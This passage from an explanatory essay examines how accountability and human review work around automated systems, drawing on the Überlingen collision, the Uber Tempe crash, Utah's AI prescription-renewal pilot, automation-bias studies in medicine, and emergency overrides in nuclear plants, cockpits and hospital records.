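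The controller had more help in the room than he realised. Skyguide had assigned a manager to coordinate with the technicians, and a system manager was also on duty, but nobody had explained their tasks to him. The BFU concluded that he could not safely perform all the jobs he had taken on. It also found that one controller could normally have handled three aircraft, which may be why he did not call his colleague back before the telephones failed.

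Skyguide required the radar and communications to be working properly and the visual alert to be on before one controller could be left in charge of a sector. These requirements appear in the appendices to BFU's report, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Neither condition was met that night. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, argued in a formal dissent that BFU should have said more about the managers' failure to assess the risk and keep both controllers at work.

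Russia and Switzerland dissented too. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend and had a real chance to avoid the collision. Switzerland wanted the BFU to add that the Tupolev had descended below its assigned level. Each of the three states drew attention to people outside its own country. A particular weakness of Russia's argument is that the Boeing's crew would have had to second-guess an advisory that their procedures told them to follow.

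### The Swiss verdicts

The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, works to prevent further accidents, and under German law its purpose does not include assigning blame. It named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent. It also named systemic causes, which were the confused TCAS rules, the night staffing and the managers' tolerance of that staffing. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

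In February 2004, three months before BFU published its report, a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev went to the controller's home and killed him. In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the fourth was fined.

In one important respect, the convictions held people accountable for what they could control. Managers could have changed the roster or postponed the technical work, much as an accountable manager can add staff to a hangar. The controller could have noticed the conflict earlier, but he could not restore the telephone lines or the visual alert.

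### The moral crumple zone

*Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, from the University of Miami School of Law, outlines an early version of Elish's argument that sharing control between people and machines complicates accountability, even with a human "in the loop".

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automation, along with the press coverage of them, and argues that people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over the system's behaviour. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an operator is easier to identify than a staffing decision made years earlier.

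Whether a case fits this idea depends on how much control the operator had and whether anyone else was also blamed. At Überlingen, the controller had some control. The BFU calculated that an instruction one minute earlier would have kept the required distance between the aircraft. But he was working without the colleague and the alert that might have prompted him to give it then.

The court did not blame the controller alone, so the verdicts count against the idea that the law always blames the person closest to the accident. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the controller was dead by then and nobody can know whether prosecutors would otherwise have charged him alongside the managers, or instead of some of them. The idea of a crumple zone also covers public blame, not just legal liability, and a grieving father had already held the controller personally responsible.

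### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber's developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving.

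Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In Zurich, one controller was also working alone on the night of the Überlingen collision, although the controllers had arranged this informally.

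In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Tempe fits the second half of Elish's description better than Überlingen does, because criminal responsibility fell on the person nearest the accident. It fits the first half less well, because Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel, and a driver watching the road might well have stopped in time. She was partly to blame, but she did not design the software, disable the emergency braking or decide to work alone. The criminal case covered her share of the failure and left Uber's to regulators and a private settlement with Herzberg's family.

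### The case for a named person

A good reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. If only Uber could face consequences, a safety driver would have less reason to put the phone away. A large company may also treat a fine as a cost of business, while an engineer who signs a release risks losing their licence.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have this effect. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference,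 although those who already felt responsible for their performance checked the automation more.

This reply is strongest when extra care by the named person can make a difference. A safety driver can watch the road more closely, and a certifying engineer can repeat a test. The Zurich controller could have been perfectly diligent and still not received the calls from Karlsruhe. Naming him would not have given the managers a reason to fix the telephones, so they needed duties of their own. Elish's argument is for keeping personal accountability but matching it to what each person could control.

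### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves some of this liability to organisations. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. This will usually be the manufacturer or software developer. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving that arise from how the vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is on. A vehicle that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator.

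The user keeps duties that the software cannot perform, such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy. The Act also creates offences for organisations that withhold safety information or give false information, and managers can be liable in some circumstances. Accountability can therefore fall on named individuals in the company as well as on the user.

Like the TCAS rules, the Act defines when responsibility transfers. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take over. Once that period ends, the user loses the immunity, even if the car is still driving itself. The user must be warned before becoming responsible, whereas at Überlingen responsibility could pass without the controller knowing. Whether the period is long enough will depend on the car and the traffic.

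The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested it. It would probably not have helped Vasquez, because the immunity covers vehicles that regulators have authorised as safe to drive themselves, and a test car with a safety driver has not yet been shown to be safe in that way. During trials, the safety driver can still be prosecuted for failing to intervene.

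## Medicine: passing AI advice to a physician, and whether the physician catches errors

A physician usually has time to read the reasons for a treatment suggested by an AI system before approving it, while a safety driver has to notice a failure as the car is moving. A qualified person's approval should therefore have a better chance of catching errors in medicine than in driving. American lawmakers have already relied on such approval in deciding which medical software a regulator must examine.

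### When advice software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Software must meet four criteria to qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. The maker must intend that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*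 (2026), the professional should not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug to a physician, and shows the guideline and kidney results behind the suggestion, can be excluded from device law. The exclusion no longer applies if the company offers the same suggestion directly to patients, because a patient is not a health professional. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms remains a device even if a radiologist checks every image.

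When software qualifies as a non-device, the FDA does not examine it before sale, and the physician's review takes the place of the agency's. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends the physician to be able to do, so the software does not become a device if a physician repeatedly accepts its suggestions without checking the guidelines. EASA's proposed test for AI tools in approved organisations is stricter on this point because it depends on whether people actually verify the outputs.

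The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a physician one specific diagnosis or treatment generally counted as a medical device, partly because the FDA thought people were more likely to defer to a single answer than to a list. According to Covington, critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that this version added conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA will now not enforce all the device requirements for certain programs that recommend a single option, though those programs may still legally be devices, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

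The change has some merit, because when only one treatment is reasonable, showing two implausible alternatives would not help the physician think. But a physician who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with and must look for reasons to doubt it. The FDA made the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They also point out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI.

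### A draft consultation for a physician to approve

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. This version, called guardrailed AMIE, can question patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. For example, it can ask whether chest pain gets worse on the stairs, but it should not tell the patient that the heart is the probable cause.

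After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews and edits both on a separate screen and decides what the patient will receive. The physician remains accountable for that decision, and only the physician may approve what is sent, much as only an authorised person may sign an aircraft's release after maintenance.

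The researchers ran a randomised trial with 60 scenarios, in which actors played patients in text conversations. They compared the system with two groups of clinicians, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups took histories under the same restrictions as the system and also sent their drafts to a physician.

Raters found that guardrailed AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, compared with 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Primary care physicians did worse than both. AMIE's rate is respectable as a measure of human-like discretion but weak as a permission control, since a maintenance system that let an unauthorised person release an aircraft one time in ten would soon be withdrawn. In most of the failures, though, the raters found only one piece of individual advice.

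The AI also took fuller histories. It drew out every "red flag", a symptom that may indicate something dangerous, 64.2% of the time, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. If a summary doesn't mention weight loss, the physician reviewing it can't tell whether the patient denied losing weight or nobody asked, so the draft should list the questions the system did not ask.

After the physicians' review, raters judged the notes, messages and decisions that began with AMIE better than those from either group of clinicians. Physicians also spent less time on a review than physicians in the same research team's earlier study had spent on a whole consultation. Because the times come from two different studies, they give only a rough idea of the time saved.

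Unlike actors with a script, who have a definite illness and tidy answers, real patients forget their medicines, change their story and sometimes look much sicker than they sound, which a text conversation would hide. The clinicians in the comparison groups also worked in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The final decisions may have been better only because the drafts were better. To learn how often physicians stop bad drafts, researchers have to give them some on purpose.

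### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Guardrailed AMIE leaves every decision about treatment to a physician. Utah is testing whether software from the company Doctronic can make one such decision itself, which is whether to renew a prescription that a licensed professional has already written. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose.

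Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for the state to set aside particular rules during a test, but the agency that regulates the field must agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. Officials and the company signed their contract in October 2025, and the office has published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract runs for 12 months, and the office may extend it once by up to another 12.

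The contract does not change federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

#### Identity, drugs and escalation

Patients first prove their identity through an outside service that meets a NIST standard for identity checks. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software compares the name on it with the verified identity. If it cannot match them, it does not renew the prescription and gives the patient an address for technical support. The software also searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

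These checks establish who is asking and that somebody once prescribed the drug. The software asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests to judge whether the patient should keep taking the drug. Much of this information depends on the patient's memory. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not, for example, whether the patient's kidneys are failing. A doctor may also have told the patient to stop a drug that still appears active in the record.

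The approved list contains about 190 common medicines. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure. The office proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory results before renewing any of these three drugs.

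The office proposed these conditions in May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised the list. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the blood thinners, the software would ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. Permission to renew any drug on the list was too broad, as was permission based on job title in the hangar.

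Software must also escalate a case when the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be harming the patient. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it back for review.

In all these cases, the request goes to a physician who works with Doctronic. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. The company leaves it to patients to tell their own doctors. Doctronic therefore does not consult a doctor who stopped the drug last week, though that doctor is the person most likely to catch the mistake of renewing it.

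#### Fewer reviews as the trial goes on

Physicians check less of the software's work with each stage of the contract. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar plan that Utah has since approved for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
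| A physician checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| The software sends the prescription, and a physician checks it afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, with weekly reviews |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

News reports differ on the review required at each stage of Doctronic's Utah pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much more demanding than a review of 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians sample only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the contract calls for them all to be checked.

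A review of 250 patients would expose a system that often goes wrong, but it could easily miss rare and serious errors. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in a thousand, and that reviewers recognise every such mistake when they see it. The chance that none occurs among the first 250 patients is

$$0.999^{250}\approx0.78$$

so about three trials in four would look perfectly clean. Even after 1,250 patients, the chance of seeing no dangerous mistake is about 29%. In the final stage, if the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten dangerous mistakes, a sample of 5–10% would contain one of them at most on average. Utah will therefore depend heavily on patients and pharmacists to report harm.

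#### Who answers for a renewal

Under the contract, Doctronic is fully responsible for operating and monitoring its system, and injured patients keep every legal remedy they had before. The company must also protect the state offices from claims arising from the trial.

The licensing division promises not to discipline a health professional for relying on the AI if they are only the named prescriber for a renewal and do not deal directly with the patient or another health professional. A patient could therefore hold a prescription in the name of a physician whom the division has agreed not to discipline for the renewal. Chloe, by contrast, is accountable for any release she signs.

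Doctronic's public terms of service differed from the contract on liability. They included a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. It argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The company had already taken out malpractice insurance for the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

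State officials later listed changes to the terms among the trial's improvements in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford University thought the original contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. She also warned that a company might extend an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

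#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision and that the trial therefore already met the standard of care. The board only advises the department and could not itself stop the trial.

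In its memorandum, the office argued more broadly that many doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It added that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and that people who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The board was comparing the software with a careful doctor, but for some patients the realistic alternative is a rushed doctor or no doctor.

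But the office conceded that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency departments is incomplete. Pharmacists and emergency staff can see the patient, and a full medical record helps most with long-term illness, which Doctronic's trial covers. As a compromise, the office said Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and should record why any patients decline.

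#### Results by late 2026

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first or a second physician found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. This way of counting is generous, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Out of every 100 requests, the first physician approved about 65 renewals, which nobody reviewed again, and questioned six or seven, of which the second physician cleared about four.

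The data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work" while doctors remain in the loop. If the physicians tended to go along with the software, their agreement with it would look the same as if they had checked it well. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most informative if the new reviewers judged each request without seeing the AI's recommendation.

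About three months into the trial, the office wrote on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

The trial moved more slowly than planned. In October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state had removed one drug according to its slides, or two according to HealthDay. The American College of Physicians (2026) had urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

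Utah also expanded the experiment that month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes agreements with three more companies, including Nolla and a second renewal service, August AI. Unlike Doctronic's app, Nolla's may start a treatment, but only with one of eight creams or similar skin products. State officials seem to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic, because Nolla met with the medical board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

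### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Utah's officials defended the trial by saying that a physician reviews everything. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection such review gives in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

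Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references as well as recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly split the physicians into two equal groups. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

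Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 21. The physicians did not have to follow the advice or even read it, and they had been warned in training that it could be wrong.

The trial was small, and its participants had no patient to examine. Both groups had AI advice, so the result does not show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The errors were also far more frequent than buyers would accept in a commercial product, which could make the result too pessimistic or too optimistic. Physicians may read answers more sceptically after catching an error, and may hardly read them after seeing 300 good ones in a row.

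Experience only partly protects physicians from following wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 45%.

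Those figures give a rough idea of how many errors might remain after a physician signs off. If a system gets 200 of 10,000 requests wrong and the reviewer corrects 45% of those errors, 110 remain, each approved by a qualified person. Reviewing renewals is a different task from reading mammograms, so the correction rate for renewals could be much better or worse. Utah could measure it by adding altered cases to the physicians' queue, blocking those cases from being sent to a pharmacy, and counting how many the physicians stop.

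### Making the reviewer decide first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists did better when they recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Those who had to record theirs beforehand agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had more encouraging results in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates using an AI system that sometimes gave poor suggestions. Some participants had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation with each suggestion, but participants liked them least.

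Whether physicians see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less than one would expect. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with an AI system or with conventional resources. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those without the AI averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders was not significant. However, the AI alone scored 90%, so its advice was mostly good, and the study gives little idea of which order would help more when the advice is bad.

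The FDA's fourth criterion depends on explanation, which is also a limited remedy. A physician who reads "renew: kidney function normal in March" in November can notice that the result is eight months old. If the software gives a fluent argument without the date, the physician may find it more convincing and have less to check. The most useful explanations are probably plain facts, such as the laboratory result, the dose and the relevant line of the guideline.

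A qualified person's approval is still worth having, because the physicians in these experiments often overruled bad advice, and a physician, unlike software, can be questioned in court about a decision. But an organisation should count that approval as a safety measure only in proportion to the errors it stops, which the organisation has to measure. If it holds physicians accountable for the errors they miss, it also owes them the source data and enough time to check the advice. Otherwise physicians may become the company's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

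### Why pilots and mechanics might do better or worse

These percentages do not apply directly to aviation. A physician reading a written case has only the same few paragraphs as the AI, whereas Ben can run tests whose results do not depend on the tool. If he follows the manual, he may catch far more errors than a physician who only reads the case.

A captain with five minutes to approve a new route is in a worse position to catch an error than the physicians in Pakistan, who had more than twelve minutes for each case. Pilots do rehearse failures in simulators, which might make them quicker to doubt a bad recommendation but might equally teach them to trust equipment that almost never fails outside the simulator.

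An airline or a maintenance company could find out at modest cost by giving a few dozen engineers realistic faults on a training rig, with a wrong AI diagnosis for some of the faults, and recording whether each engineer still carried out the valve test. Whether they do the test matters more than their final answer, because an engineer who skips it and happens to replace the right part would also skip it when the tool is wrong.

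## Nuclear plants and hospitals: exceptions to authorisation in an emergency

There can be good reasons to break an authorisation rule in an emergency. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient who is not assigned to her in the hospital's software. A reactor crew may find that their licence forbids the one action that would keep the fuel cool. A system without exceptions can block the only person able to prevent harm. But if an exception is easy to use, people start using it in routine work because it is quicker than getting the right permission.

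An emergency override is a permitted, recorded departure from normal authorisation or procedure to prevent harm. Its designers have to decide who may use it, whether anyone must approve it first, and who checks its use afterwards.

### Who may touch a reactor's controls

Section 50.54 of the US nuclear regulations sets conditions for every power reactor's operating licence. In the June 2026 text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, only licensed operators and senior operators may manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised training. Staff may use other equipment that could change the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

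The regulations also require these people to be present. While a plant with one reactor is running, it must have at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

Until the early 1980s, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules did not allow a plant's crew to deviate under any circumstances from the licence or its technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run. The NRC acknowledged in a 1982 proposal that compliance could get in the way of protecting the public in some emergencies, and it adopted an exception in 1983.

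Under paragraph (x), the plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent". Suppose opening a valve would help cool the reactor but break a pressure limit. If the crew can see that a backup pump would cool the reactor adequately within the limits, they must use the pump. The exception doesn't let them break a limit just to avoid an expensive shutdown.

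Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. The rule about who may operate the controls is also a licence condition, so the exception, read literally, could cover it. Under that reading, a senior operator with burned hands could tell an unlicensed technician which switch to turn.

### Approval from someone without a licence

The words "at minimum" caused some confusion. An industry template for security plans required the emergency director, the highest-ranking person on site, to get a senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. The NRC replied in a draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that plants may require both people to agree but don't have to. If staff who outrank the senior operator are available, the decision passes to them, and they need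 neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement.

There is a case for this reading because an emergency director may know about the wind direction, the evacuation and a second damaged reactor, while the senior operator is watching one set of instruments. But the director may also know less about what the valve will do. At Überlingen, the copilot seated behind the instructor understood the TCAS command better than the instructor, who had the authority. Requiring the director and the operator to agree would bring the operator's knowledge into the decision, but it would take some time and could end in deadlock.

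Under the reporting rule, also on eCFR, the plant must then notify the NRC of the departure from its technical specifications as soon as practical, and always within an hour. Reporting doesn't slow the action, and it lets someone outside the plant start asking questions while the crew still remember what they saw.

### The rules in 2026

Both paragraphs were still in force in the June 2026 text. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the NRC's newer Part 53, a separate set of rules for licensing reactors, uses the same test for an emergency departure but allows more people to approve one. At plants that do not depend on operators to limit an accident, a "generally licensed reactor operator" can approve it.

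That licence works quite differently from Chloe's. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job may involve manipulating the controls is licensed automatically if they observe certain restrictions. This is close to pure role-based authorisation, because the plant confers the licence by giving someone the job. It may be reasonable if the reactor's design leaves little room for human error, but it makes the plant's hiring and training more important.

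Part 53 also allows a plant to adjust its output to follow demand for electricity if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse demands that would challenge safe operation. A person must still approve an emergency departure. This difference makes sense because refusing a change usually leaves the plant within limits that engineers have analysed, while a departure takes it outside them.

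Power Magazine describes a proposal of 1 July 2026 for further changes, with 17 measures across several parts of the nuclear regulations, including Part 50 and its emergency preparedness rules. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes a separate final rule that also amends Part 50. That rule concerns licence applicants who want to reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors and does not deal with decisions in the control room.

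### A captain needs no approval

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may deviate from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. With smoke in the cockpit, for example, the captain could exceed the low-altitude speed limit to land sooner. Nobody has to approve this first, and section 91.3 requires a written report only if the FAA asks for one.

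The difference comes mostly from who is available to give approval and how much time there is. A reactor's control room always has a senior operator in it, so a junior operator can get approval in a few seconds. In a cockpit, the only other pilot usually ranks below the captain. The dispatcher shares authority over the flight in normal conditions, but is on the ground and can't smell smoke in the cockpit. If the captain had to call for permission, the decision would depend on a radio link that might fail and on a dispatcher who is worse placed to make it.

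Both rules also give the exception to someone who is present and has broad responsibility for the plant or the flight. A senior operator, like a captain, can decide to depart from the rules without asking anyone. At the plant, people below that rank need prior approval, and on a flight, the copilot can't use section 91.3 to overrule the captain.

| | Reactor licence | Captain in flight | Hospital record |
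|---|---|---|---|
| What the person may do | Depart from the licence or technical specifications | Deviate from the flight rules | Open a record that the system has blocked |
| Approval beforehand | A senior operator or a more senior person | None | None, but the user gives a reason |
| Check afterwards | Report to the NRC within an hour | Written report if the FAA asks | Audit of the access log |

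### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals call their exception "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department, and the doctor tries to open his record to check for allergies. The software blocks her because he is not her patient. She selects the emergency option, types "unconscious, allergies unknown", and the record opens. The system logs her name, the time and the reason so that someone can later check whether she needed access.

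Hospitals have good reason to let a doctor decide for herself whether to open a record in an emergency. Wrongly refusing her access could kill the patient within minutes, while wrongly allowing it harms his privacy. Nobody can undo that harm once she has read, say, his psychiatric history. But the hospital can discipline people who snoop, and it hopes the audit will deter most of them.

That hope depends on overrides being rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions, and found their use "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The study is twenty years old and covers one record system, so we can't infer from it how often hospital staff override blocks today. It does show that an emergency route can become a routine means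 of access.

Frequent overrides may mean that the software's roles don't fit the work, so they don't prove that staff were snooping. Patients move between wards, specialists advise on people they have never met, and a night doctor covers three departments. If the roles don't reflect this, staff have to declare an exception to do their ordinary work. After typing a reason forty times in a week, a nurse will probably type whatever is shortest, and the auditor will learn nothing from it.

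Checking the log then becomes a large job in itself. In a Norwegian student thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation of a fictional hospital indicated that auditing every override at a large hospital would be unfeasible, and that even a few percent would take a great deal of work. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose staff use 2,000 overrides a day and each takes five minutes to review:

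$$2{,}000\times 5\ \text{minutes}\approx 167\ \text{hours}$$

That is a day's work for about 21 people, so one full-time reviewer could check roughly 5% of the overrides. If two overrides a day were improper, a random sample of that size would include one about every ten days, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as improper.

A hospital could target its reviews better, for example at staff who opened the record of a colleague or a neighbour. It could also reduce the number of overrides by correcting the permissions that make them necessary. The thesis suggests replacing role-based access with decision-based access, in which permission follows from decisions about a patient's care. For example, a doctor's referral to a heart specialist would give the specialist access to the patient's record without an override.

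Giving everyone wider access would be a simpler way to reduce overrides, but it would let staff read more records without giving a reason. The auditor's job would also look much easier, so a hospital that judges its system only by the number of overrides could easily make this mistake. It should also count how many records each person can open on an ordinary day.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon

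The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses generative AI, but not for these decisions. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), announced in November 2024 that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document search system from the company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* reports that the system was said to be the first generative AI deployed on site at a US nuclear plant.

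Neutron helps plant employees find documents in a very large collection of records. PG&E introduced it in stages. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president there, expected full deployment by the third quarter of 2025, when the system would also search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), she likens it to a "copilot" for finding data and says it is not a "decision-maker".

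By March 2026, PG&E was describing Neutron's use in maintenance. Business Insider (2026) reports Zawalick's example of a valve repair that could not begin until staff had gathered documents. Gathering them would typically have taken about 180 days, and she said a team of the same size could do it within 40 days with Neutron. The figures are the company's own, and they measure how fast people found documents. They don't show whether the documents were complete or whether the repair went better.

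Atomic Canyon has since launched a second assistant, NIVA, which searches knowledge from across the nuclear industry. The company describes Neutron as the version inside a plant, connected to that plant's procedures, maintenance history and licensing documents, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

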